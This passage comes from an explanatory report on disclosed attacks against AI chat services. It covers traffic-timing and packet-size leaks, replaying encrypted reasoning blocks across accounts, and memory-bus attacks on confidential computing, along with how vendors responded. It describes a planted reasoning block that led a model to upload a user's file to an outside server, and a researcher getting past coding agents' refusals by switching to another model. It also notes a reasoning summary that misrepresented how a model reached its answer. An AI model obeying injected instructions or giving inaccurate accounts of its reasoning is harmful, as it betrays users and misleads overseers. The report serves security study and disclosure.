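According to the paper's results table, the attack accurately reconstructed 27% of opening sentences and inferred the topic of 53%. For whole replies, the figures were 9% and 38%. The abstract presents the opening-sentence figures as results for replies. Cloudflare reproduced the examples that the researchers supplied, but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. An attacker has no way to check whether a plausible reconstruction is correct.

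Around February 1, 2024, Weiss and colleagues notified every vendor on their list, which included OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Most acknowledged the problem and fixed it within a month, and some asked the researchers to test their fixes. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid bug bounties. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not respond to messages sent over six weeks. The attack became public on March 14.

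The quick response is understandable, since the attack could expose private text and the fix was simple. Cloudflare added a field of random length to each streamed message, which required no changes by customers. It also padded replies from other companies' models that passed through its gateway, so customers didn't have to wait for those companies to act.

### Using the speed of the reply

Padding hides token lengths but not timing. Carlini and Nasr's attack still worked after services had fixed the length leak. In tests on ChatGPT's website, they used packet sizes as well as timing. They could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time after a single message, and they identified which of ten languages a reply was in about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

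Claude 3 Opus at first seemed much less vulnerable, because Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which obscured the timing. In a test with two known prompts, the attack was right only 60% of the time. But each token added roughly 150 bytes, so the packet's size revealed how many tokens it contained. After Carlini and Nasr corrected for this, accuracy rose to 100%.

These timing patterns can go out of date. After a month, a classifier trained on GPT-3.5 suddenly did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. Classifiers trained on Claude models still worked.

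Carlini and Nasr also used open models to try to recover a secret number from a prompt. The attacker has to add questions to the victim's prompt and make the victim's software send it repeatedly, which is much harder than watching traffic.

They told OpenAI in January 2024 and Anthropic in April, then published in October. They don't report how either company responded.

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* describes another speculative-decoding attack, one that counts how many drafted tokens the large model accepts in each round. Schneier reproduces the paper's abstract in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. When the model's replies varied little, the attack was 78 to 100% accurate at identifying which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. When replies varied more, accuracy fell to 24% for one type of speculative decoding, compared with 2% by chance.

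### Training a classifier to spot one topic

The attacker in *Whisper Leak* tries to pick out conversations on one sensitive topic from everything else people ask. The attacker might be an internet provider, a government agency or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network, and only has to record traffic. The attack doesn't require recovering any words or knowing the exact prompt.

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as their test topic. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each one 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from the question-and-answer website Quora, and added random spaces so that cached prompts wouldn't distort the timings. They kept 20 versions out of training to test whether a classifier could recognize new wording.

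The researchers tried three kinds of classifier on 28 models: a set of decision trees, a recurrent neural network, and a small language model adapted to read packet sizes and times. In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald said that collecting the data for one provider's model took about a week on a rented machine. Bar Or added that an attacker might need a separate classifier for each model.

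They measured each classifier by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two into one score, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and, according to the paper, 50% for guessing. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

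Packet sizes alone were usually enough to infer the topic. For Mistral Large, they gave a score of 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64%. Timing mattered more for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at once. Timing alone gave a score of 83% for that model, and adding packet sizes raised it only to 84%.

The classifiers measured more than the length of the replies. In live trials, Bar Or saw one identify the topic before the reply had finished. Questions about money or laundry machines didn't trigger it. But the published tests don't measure how often a classifier would confuse money laundering with a similar legal topic, such as tax evasion. They also cover only single questions, not longer conversations.

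### Finding one conversation in 10,000

Almost half the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, while in ordinary traffic hardly any would be. So a high score on this data doesn't mean that most flags would be correct in real surveillance.

Suppose an attacker monitors a million conversations, 100 of which are about the topic, and the classifier catches 50 of those. The number of false flags depends on the false-positive rate, the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags.

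| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.001% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

A classifier that is wrong about only one unrelated conversation in 1,000 would still produce 20 false flags for every correct one.

McDonald and Bar Or made a similar calculation, assuming 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about the topic. Their projections for five of the models varied widely.

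| Model | Tokens sent at once | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 1 | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 55.3 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Precision was 100% at 20% recall for 17 models, and at 50% recall for eight. These figures look much better than the ones in the worked example, but they rest on a small test. They fit a test set of about 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the 11,716. One false flag among 2,343 is a rate of 0.043%, and at 50% recall the projected precision is then

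0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 × 0.00043) ≈ 10.5%

This matches the figure for GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5 Plus, so the difference between 100% and 10.5% seems to come from a single conversation.

Finding no false flags in 2,343 unrelated conversations is also statistically compatible with a true false-flag rate as high as about 0.13%, which would put precision below 4%. To show 90% precision at 50% recall with 95% confidence, the researchers would have needed about 540,000 unrelated conversations with no false flags. They do recommend a "conservative interpretation" of the projections. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post announcing the work, also includes a caveat but calls the attack "a practical threat, not just a theoretical one".

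The attack could be useful even with low precision. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier in the worked example would narrow a million conversations to about 10,000, which a government could compare with other information about the users. A user who often asked about the topic would also be flagged more often than false positives alone would explain. And a government willing to act on weak evidence could harm people it flagged by mistake.

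Attackers could also improve the classifier by training it on more data. When McDonald and Bar Or collected a larger dataset for GPT-4o, with 121,111 conversations, accuracy was still rising as they added training data. An internet provider already has the access this attack requires, because it carries the traffic.

### The same report, different responses

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, with help from Microsoft's security response team. According to the paper, they notified 28 providers, but they tested 28 models on only 11 companies' services, so they either notified companies they hadn't tested or counted models as providers. They sent each company technical details, and demonstrations on request. Proposals for shared reporting are meant to reduce this burden.

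| Provider | Response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fixed in August 2025 with a field of random text called "obfuscation" |
| xAI | Fixed in August 2025 |
| Mistral | Fixed in September 2025 with a similar field called "p" |
| Microsoft | Rated the risk moderate and fixed its Azure-hosted models in October 2025 |
| Others, not named | Declined to make a fix, or did not answer repeated messages |

Microsoft was the last of the four to finish, although its own employees had found the problem.

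The reasons for declining are not public, and McDonald and Bar Or write only that these providers cited "various rationales". Judging by their measurements, a provider with results like those for Gemini 1.5 Flash, where more than 99% of flags would be false, could reasonably have given the report low priority. A service with results like GPT-4o mini's would have had a much weaker case for doing so. Outsiders can't tell whether the refusals were sensible without knowing which providers declined and why.

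Leaving out the names did little to hide the unfixed services from attackers. The paper lists scores for all 28 models, and the researchers released their code for collecting traffic and training classifiers. Anyone could use that code to check which services still leaked. In its blog post, Microsoft advises users to choose providers that have fixed the problem, but names only four.

The researchers published in November, about five months after the first notices, well beyond the customary 90 days. The delay gave willing providers time to act, but it couldn't protect traffic already recorded. Bar Or pointed out that an attacker can store encrypted conversations and classify them later. The attacker would still need training data that matched the service as it was when the traffic was recorded, which would be hard to collect after a fix.

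iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack. This is only weak reassurance, because someone who merely records traffic leaves nothing for the user or provider to notice.

### What the defenses achieve and cost

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses, measuring padding on Azure's live service and simulating the other two on recorded traffic. The main comparison uses GPT-4o mini, which was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

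| Defense | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data in each message |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger pieces |
| Injecting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Some other models benefited more. Adding fake packets lowered the score of an attack using only packet sizes from 90% to 72% for xAI's Grok 3 mini, though it didn't lower the score at all for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the simulation, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most models. But attacks on Alibaba's Qwen models still scored 99%, even though those models already sent more than four tokens at a time.

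Microsoft concluded that padding had reduced the attack on Azure to a level that was no longer a practical risk. The attack's 92.9% score with padding doesn't rule this out, because a classifier with such a score can still produce mostly false flags when the topic is rare. In the main tests, the attack on GPT-4o mini on Azure scored 93.4% without padding, and its projected precision at 10% recall was 2.3%, though that figure is also consistent with a single false flag. The researchers published no such projection for the padded service, so it is unclear whether padding made the attack impractical.

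The stronger argument for padding is its low overhead. McDonald called it "extremely cheap" and recommended combining it with sending tokens in batches of about ten, which modern models generate so quickly that users would hardly notice the delay. Bar Or suggested turning off streaming when nobody is waiting to read the reply, such as when software labels files in the background.

A service can remove the timing signal completely by sending packets at a constant rate, with an empty one whenever no token is ready. Carlini and Nasr calculated how much traffic and delay this would add. Sending one packet every 10 milliseconds adds almost no delay but increases traffic by 50 to 300%. Sending one every 80 milliseconds increases traffic by less than 10% and delays each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. McDonald and Bar Or preferred fake packets because they don't slow the reply, but they left much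 more of the signal in place.

### Leaks that remain after the fixes

A fix at one point in a service may not cover every route to the user. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defenses in only one. OpenAI, for example, padded its web chat but not the interface that developers use. This may explain why OpenAI needed another fix in 2025, after responding to the token-length attack in 2024. Many companies that build applications on somebody else's model can't easily add padding, because it requires changes to the streaming format.

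Zhang and colleagues then tried to reconstruct whole conversations with medical and legal chatbots. The attacker first uses the same application and records the traffic from many conversations. After capturing a victim's traffic, the attacker finds the most similar recordings and asks a language model to write a reply that fits both their content and the victim's packet pattern. Another model infers the likely question from that reply. On average, this recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation. The narrow subject made the task easier, since the attacker already knew that the victim was, for instance, describing symptoms or discussing a contract.

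In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. From the traffic alone, they could distinguish six kinds of user request with 76.7% accuracy, against about 17% by chance. For groups of AI agents working together, they could distinguish ten kinds of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. They could still detect the task when they saw only one agent's traffic.

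The researchers ran the models on their own server, so the results don't show how well the commercial providers' fixes work. None of the providers that declined or ignored the 2025 report appears to have announced a change of position in 2026.

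## Replaying encrypted reasoning between accounts

Providers encrypt the model's reasoning so that even the customers who receive it can't read it. In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that a customer could take an encrypted passage from one account and use it in another. Green could not show that this did serious harm, and neither of the two companies that received his report promised a fix. By August, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues had used the same weakness to recover passwords and personal data from published session logs (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026).

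### Why customers hold text they can't read

Before a reasoning model answers, it writes out intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought. The major providers hide these steps and show at most a summary, partly to stop competitors from distilling their models, which means training weaker models on the outputs of stronger ones. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three rival laboratories had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that one of them, Moonshot, had also tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning.

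Reasoning is useful to a competitor because it contains the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer itself. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers reconstructed an approximation of GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning from its answers and summaries. A small model trained on these reconstructions scored 76.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% for one trained on the answers alone.

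The model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, for example after it looks something up with a tool. The provider could store the reasoning, but that takes space, and some customers choose a mode in which the provider keeps none of their data. So the provider encrypts the reasoning with a key that only it holds and sends the encrypted block to the customer. The customer's application returns the block with the next request, along with the earlier turns of the conversation, and the server decrypts it for the model.

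Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes this arrangement for Claude. Each block includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer must return unchanged. Any readable text that comes with it is a summary written by a different model.

### Binding a block to its context

The providers appear to use authenticated encryption, which hides the text and also lets the server detect any change to it. This doesn't stop anyone from sending a genuine, unchanged block in the wrong place, which is known as a replay. To prevent replays, the provider has to bind each block to the context in which it was created. The server can do this by computing a tag and attaching it to the block:

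tag = MAC(key, encrypted reasoning, context)

A MAC, or message authentication code, is a function that nobody can compute correctly without the key. When a block comes back, the server recomputes the tag using the context of the new request. If the context includes the account number, an unaltered block created in account 17 will fail the check in account 42.

The provider can choose what to count as context. Each choice prevents a different kind of reuse but hinders some legitimate customers.

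| Context in the check | Reuse it prevents | Ordinary use it complicates |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Sending a block copied from somebody else's log | Moving a conversation to another account or cloud platform |
| Preceding conversation | Sending a block in an unrelated or altered conversation | Shortening a long conversation, or changing its tools midway |
| Model | Having a different model read the block | Switching models during a conversation |

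Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), an incident report from January, describes several hours in which customers got errors about invalid blocks. Anthropic advised them not to mix traffic between its own service and the Amazon and Google platforms that also offer Claude, which suggests that some customers had relied on moving blocks between platforms.

### What Green found in May

Green came across the blocks while setting up an AI agent, when an error message mentioned a signature in Claude's thinking. Over a weekend, with a coding agent running the experiments, Green found that the server rejected a block if any encrypted part of it was changed. But both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted old, unaltered blocks out of order, in other sessions and in other accounts. OpenAI also accepted them across models.

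Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single global key for all its customers. This would matter most to customers who had asked the provider to keep none of their data, because one rarely changed key would protect everyone's reasoning. The inference is plausible but not certain. According to Panfilov and colleagues, a block's header can identify the key that encrypted it. Even if every account had its own key, a server that looked up that key without checking who had sent the block would still accept blocks from other accounts. In either case, the provider hadn't bound the blocks to accounts.

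A server might accept a replayed block without the model using it. Most of Green's replays had no visible effect. In one test, though, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and when Green replayed that session's block in a new session on a different account, the model produced the same number without being asked for it.

Green then tried to turn this into an attack. Green had the model reason about a secret it had been told not to reveal, then replayed the encrypted block in a session set up to encourage disclosure. The model mostly kept obeying the original instruction. Green suspected that some request would extract the secret but couldn't find one, and conceded that the experiments showed only that information a model would give openly might also end up in an encrypted block.

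Green described another risk from replays but did not demonstrate it. If a company's chat application passed users' input to the model carelessly, a malicious user might insert a reasoning block from elsewhere. The model could then treat the block as its own earlier reasoning and behave unpredictably.

The post also describes a side channel that doesn't involve replays. Suppose an application's instructions contain a secret number that the model must not reveal. An attacker can request a task that takes much more reasoning if a particular binary digit of the secret is 1 than if it is 0. The visible answer is the same either way, but a 1 produces a longer block and a slower reply. Green recovered an eight-digit binary secret from a test application using ten trials per digit. Binding blocks to accounts wouldn't prevent this leak, because it comes from the amount of reasoning.

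OpenAI's Codex, the agent that ran most of the experiments, stopped until Green submitted photographs of a driver's license. Later, both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code refused to help extract confidential information, so Green switched to Moonshot's Kimi 2.6. These safeguards delayed a researcher who intended to report the results, but an attacker could have switched models just as easily.

### Two replies and a blog post

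Green reported the replays and the side channel through both companies' bug bounty programs. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the report, and Green sent the scripts too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in either finding, though it said it might change its documentation to warn application developers. This account of the replies is Green's, and neither company appears to have published its own.

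Panfilov and colleagues later wrote that "the providers" had not acknowledged any security implications. In Green's post, only Anthropic takes that position. OpenAI's reply was about whether the behavior existed, not whether it was harmful.

Green took the two replies as permission to publish and posted the work on May 29. There was no embargo because nobody was preparing a fix. The work seems to have taken less than two weeks from the first error message to publication. Green called Anthropic's decision "fine", except that it relied on application developers to be careful, but still urged both companies to manage their keys better and stop accepting blocks across sessions and accounts. Green also invited others to take the problem further.

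### What published session logs contained

Panfilov and colleagues did so within weeks. Their team included Ilia Shumailov, who had worked on the attacks on shared batches. In early July 2026, they tested services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that all three accepted blocks from other sessions and users. Unlike Green, they also found a reliable way to recover the hidden text, with only an ordinary paying customer's access.

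Outsiders don't have the original reasoning to compare with the recovered text, so the team checked it indirectly by comparing its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the researchers, gives the results in a blog post for the security company Snyk. On 120 programming problems for each model, the median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers, and 82 to 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the expected length. A text of the right length can still contain wrong words, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't verify every token.

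The attack was also cheap. They estimated that recovering 10,000 long passages would cost about $720, or roughly 7 cents each.

An attacker who wants someone else's reasoning must first obtain that person's encrypted blocks. Many developers had already published theirs in session logs, which people who use AI agents for programming or research often share in full so that others can check or repeat the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the text of 315,320 blocks.

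Some of the logs were benchmark runs, in which researchers give an agent test tasks and sometimes an invented person's details. One benchmark gives its invented person, "Alex Green", a passport and a payment card. The paper's headline figures, 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, include benchmark data. The table shows the main kinds of item found in real user sessions.

| Item | Distinct items in genuine sessions |
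|---|---|
| API keys (passwords that programs use) | 62 |
| Passwords | 33 |
| Access tokens | 24 |
| Private encryption keys | 7 |
| Names | 130 |
| Postal addresses | 36 |
| Personal email addresses | 30 |
| IP addresses | 6 |

Counting other kinds of sensitive item as well, the total for genuine sessions was 704. Across the whole collection, including benchmark runs, 0.3% of blocks and 4.9% of sessions contained at least one sensitive item. A language model labeled the items, and the team deleted the secrets after counting them, so it is unclear how many credentials still worked.

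Of these 704 items, 640 also appeared in the visible part of the conversation, where anyone who opened the file could read them without the attack. The other 64 are more troubling because their owners had no way to see them. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that some came from the model's memory and that others stayed in the blocks after the user had removed them from the visible text.

Cleaning up a session could cause a leak. When a user asked an agent to remove secrets from a project before publication, the model often listed those secrets in its hidden reasoning. The user then published a log that looked clean but contained the list in encrypted form.

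The team also demonstrated the risk Green had described, in which someone plants a block in another person's conversation. They created a block containing a malicious instruction and replayed it in a session where the user wanted a script to add a slide to a presentation. The model wrote a script that added the slide and also uploaded the file to an outside server. Someone who resumed a shared session could be attacked this way without seeing anything suspicious in the log.

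### How the providers responded the second time

Before publishing in August, Panfilov and colleagues sent full technical details and their preliminary findings to Microsoft, Hugging Face and the three model providers. All three providers acknowledged the report, and the same attacks then stopped working, less than two months after the tests in early July. According to Beurer-Kellner, the main remedy was stricter checking of the blocks, for example by tying each one to its conversation and model.

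OpenAI and Google don't appear to have publicly explained what they changed, but Anthropic has, in a help-center article called *Preserved thinking*. Anthropic acknowledges that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, and says the kind of request it now blocks is common in distillation campaigns. The server now checks that a block of encrypted reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that preceded it. For four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the check applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic finds most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, it applies to all accounts.

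On some models, Anthropic also limits a thinking block to the account that created it and any linked accounts. One reason the company gives is that thinking blocks can contain private information that nobody can see in a transcript, a risk that Panfilov and colleagues had measured. The other is that distillers whose accounts have been closed could otherwise move their collected transcripts to new accounts. According to Green, Anthropic had seen no security implications in replays in May.

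The account limit does not cover blocks from every model. According to a documentation page with the same title, it applies to blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and every Claude model can read blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and their predecessors. Blocks from these older models can apparently still move between accounts, as Green reported. Other defenses make these blocks harder to exploit. Several newer models may refuse requests for their internal reasoning, according to Anthropic, and the server can ignore blocks from accounts no longer in good standing.

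These changes help little with secrets in logs that are already public, because somebody may have read the secrets before the fix. Beurer-Kellner advises people who shared logs containing the blocks to treat any sensitive information in them as breached. For future logs, Anthropic tells developers who remove a secret from a conversation to also delete every thinking block after the point where the secret first appeared.

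The stricter checks inconvenienced developers because many applications shorten long conversations by replacing early turns with a summary, which now makes the later blocks invalid. Anthropic offers an alternative and lets developers discard the affected blocks, but warns that discarding them can greatly increase how many tokens the model produces. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. That figure covers distillation in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of binding blocks.

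Outside researchers also lost the ability to compare the hidden reasoning with the summaries that customers see, as Panfilov and colleagues had done. On one competition problem, Claude Opus 4.8 began its reasoning by stating the correct answer from memory, while the summary described a systematic calculation. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider removing the encryption from older models, so that more people can examine how models reason.

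Better binding also can't make the blocks fully secret. The model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so a customer can always try to get the model to repeat it. Binding blocks to accounts stops strangers from trying this, but the customer who created a block still can.

### Whether the first responses were reasonable

Anthropic had good reasons for its first response. Green had moved information between accounts but had mostly failed to extract anything the model was protecting, and bug bounty programs usually require proof of harm. Stricter binding would have broken working applications. Companies presumably receive many reports of odd behavior that never lead to an attack, so it would be unfair to judge this decision only by what happened next.

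OpenAI's response is harder to assess. A company has to reproduce a behavior before it can fix it, and OpenAI might have responded better to a first report that included the scripts. But the test required little more than copying a block from one account to another. OpenAI also knew how its own blocks worked, so its engineers could have checked whether the design tied a block to an account, without running anything.

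The argument for acting in May is that the providers encrypted the reasoning because they considered it sensitive, but if the server will decrypt a block for any account that sends it, the only remaining protection is the model's tendency not to repeat the contents. The social security number example had already shown that this protection could fail. Green argued more generally that providers were "better off patching holes before you see the water coming through them".

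Green's failed experiments were also less reassuring than they looked, because they involved secrets that the model had been told to withhold. Passwords in programmers' sessions usually come with no such instruction, so the tests revealed little about the people who later proved to be at risk. Green's post doesn't mention published logs, but anyone could have found these logs by searching GitHub for the blocks. Anthropic also had evidence of a motive, since it had announced in February that Moonshot was trying to obtain Claude's reasoning.

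This argument is strongest for binding blocks to accounts. That alone would have kept strangers from reading the blocks in published logs, and it disrupts most customers little. Under Anthropic's current rules, the server ignores a block from an unlinked account and the conversation continues, but the next reply is slower and more expensive. Binding blocks to conversations is much more disruptive, and it was reasonable to want evidence of an attack before imposing it on every developer. The providers could have bound blocks to accounts in May and waited to bind them to conversations.

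It is less clear whether Green's post helped attackers. It announced a weakness that had not yet been fixed, and Panfilov and colleagues built their attack on it. A malicious reader could have done the same during the summer, and there is no public evidence about whether anyone did. But people could probably have found the attack without the post. Moonshot had tried to extract Claude's reasoning months earlier, and after the August paper, according to Beurer-Kellner, many other researchers reported having found similar techniques.

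## Attacks that need access to the hardware

Some customers don't want to trust even the company that runs the server with their prompts. Chip makers offer them confidential computing, which encrypts data while the server processes it. In October 2025, researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats this protection with less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the server's memory. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks were outside their products' threat models.

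### What confidential computing promises

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor normally works on decrypted data, which anyone who controls the server's operating system can read. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates from the machine's other software. For AI inference, the TEE is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on part of a real one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists three properties that customers rely on.

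| Property | What the hardware does |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never has |
| Integrity | Detects tampering with that memory |
| Attestation | Signs a measurement of the software it loaded, so that a customer can check it before sending any data |

A chain of certificates links the signature on an attestation to the chip's manufacturer, so the customer can check it without relying on the operator's word. Intel's version of the technology for virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protected area to the graphics processor and requires one of these two on the main processor. Together they protect prompts, generated tokens, the KV cache and the model's parameters.

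### Reading secrets from the memory bus

Data travels between the processor and the memory modules along the memory bus. An interposer is a device that fits between a module and its slot and records this traffic. The recorded data is encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's servers encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them.

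*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes using this to steal the key behind Intel's attestations. Each signature requires a new secret number, k. The signing software fills a table with precomputed values, then reads k a few bits at a time and fetches the table entry for each group of bits. The invented example below uses two bits at a time.

| Bits of k | Table entry as it appears on the bus |
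|---|---|
| 00 | 7C19 |
| 01 | E4A2 |
| 10 | 05D8 |
| 11 | B36F |

If the software fetches 05D8, then B36F, then E4A2, the attacker knows that k contains the bits 10 11 01. With all of k, the attacker can calculate the private key d from the standard formula for this type of signature:

d = (s·k − z) / r mod n

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, z is a number computed from the signed message, and n is a public constant. Because k was the only missing value, recording a single signature was enough.

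Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used tweezers and a simple soldering iron to build theirs from secondhand parts, and recorded the signals with an outdated instrument designed for other purposes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes.

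The attacker also needs administrator control of the server. Intel's protections require at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels in total, and the equipment could monitor only one channel. The researchers altered the operating system to put the relevant data on that channel, emptied the processor's caches so that the data had to travel along the bus, and paused the protected software at the right moments. The server's operator, who can both open the case and log in, could carry out this version of the attack, but a technician who can only open the case could not.

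### Forging the proof of protection

The stolen key came from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trustworthy. Chuang and colleagues could use it to sign attestations for software running without protection on any processor. According to the forum post, one forged attestation contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

Physical access is much easier to obtain than it sounds, because an attacker can buy a suitable server and extract its key at home instead of breaking into a guarded data center. The attacker can then offer unprotected machines to customers as protected ones. Customers would find that their checks succeed, and would send their data to a computer whose owner could read all of it.

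The researchers defeated Nvidia's confidential computing in this way without breaking the graphics processor's own encryption. They forged the main processor's attestation and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Like the replayed reasoning blocks, the Nvidia attestation was authentic, but the checks didn't tie it to the computer it came from. They demonstrated this with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications inside TDX. A chat interface for a language model passed Nvidia's attestation while running outside any TEE.

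Researchers also extracted a signing key from a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD had added Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the host's software from seeing the encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop an interposer from reading the bus directly.

### What Intel, AMD and Nvidia answered

The TEE.Fail researchers told Intel about the attack in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. They also notified the operators of the affected services, CyberInsider reported. They published on October 28, about six months after telling Intel.

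Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier position that such physical attacks were out of scope. It had explained that position in response to WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks on an older type of memory (Intel, 2025). Intel had stated in a 2021 publication that its encryption offered "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against an attacker with physical access. It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of known flaws that many companies use to decide what to fix.

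AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, also because physical attacks were out of scope. Nvidia acknowledged the report and was preparing a public statement, according to Cybersecurity Help, but none appears to have been published.

Neither processor maker could have repaired existing chips easily. Intel told the researchers that it couldn't change the memory encryption by updating the processor's internal code. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that an earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Intel moved to the weaker method to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes, too little for a large language model, to a terabyte. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, but The Hacker News (2025) said these are likely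 to be expensive. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

### Whether "outside the threat model" is a fair answer

The answer is fair to a customer who trusts the data center and mainly fears its other tenants, or hackers who get into its software. Intel had published the limit four years earlier, and *TEE Anchor* notes that well-guarded data centers are harder to attack physically.

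Flashbots, whose BuilderNet system assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX, took this view after the researchers attacked a copy of BuilderNet in their laboratory. It replied that the attack fit its existing threat model and required no changes, because it already guarded against such attacks by allowing operators to run the system only in vetted clouds.

The answer is much weaker for customers who bought confidential computing because they didn't trust the operator. The companies had advertised protection from the operator, who is best placed to install an interposer. In *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides, Singh recommends the technology for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted", but promises protection only from "offline" physical attacks, such as reading the memory chips after the machine has been switched off.

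AMD's written exclusion is also less clear than its reply implied. AMD referred to a table in its technical paper. Rust Digger, a site that catalogs software packages, reproduces the table, which has two rows on physical access. SEV-SNP covers offline analysis of memory but not corruption of data on the bus while the virtual machine is running. An interposer that only reads the bus of a running machine fits neither row. AMD may always have meant to exclude it, but customers couldn't have known that from the table.

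Nvidia promised more than Intel and AMD did. In a white paper on its H100 graphics processor, Nvidia listed three goals for confidential computing, one of which was that interposers on the memory bus "cannot leak data or code". It excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks, and an attack using secondhand parts and a soldering iron hardly seems to fit that description. But Nvidia left the protection of the main processor's memory to Intel and AMD, which both excluded this attack, so no company had committed to meeting the goal. In August 2025, two months after the researchers notified Nvidia, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) still described the technology as securing the connections to memory and keeping "owner/operators" away from users' data.

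Relying on the price of equipment is risky too. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a customer asked about a setting that leaves the links between graphics processors unencrypted. The reply confirmed that a physical attacker could read those links but suggested that the necessary analyzer might be hard to get. People had made similar arguments about interposers when they thought one cost $170,000.

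The customers with the most to lose were networks that accept a server from anybody if it presents a valid attestation. They had no guards or contracts to protect them if attestation failed. According to Chuang and colleagues, some of these networks began requiring evidence after the disclosure that a machine was in a known data center, or accepting only particular processors. This blocks the home-built forgery, but users must now trust the data center's staff, which they had hoped to avoid. When KU Leuven (2025) announced Battering RAM, it warned that attackers could reach a server's motherboard through maintenance workers or government surveillance, and that the attack would leave no trace.

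A product's threat model defines the protection customers have bought, which the scope of a bug bounty does not. Intel and AMD could reasonably decline to fix a limit built into the hardware. But customers can't judge that limit if the sales material advertises protection from the operator and the exceptions appear only in a technical document.

### Attacks that need only software on the machine

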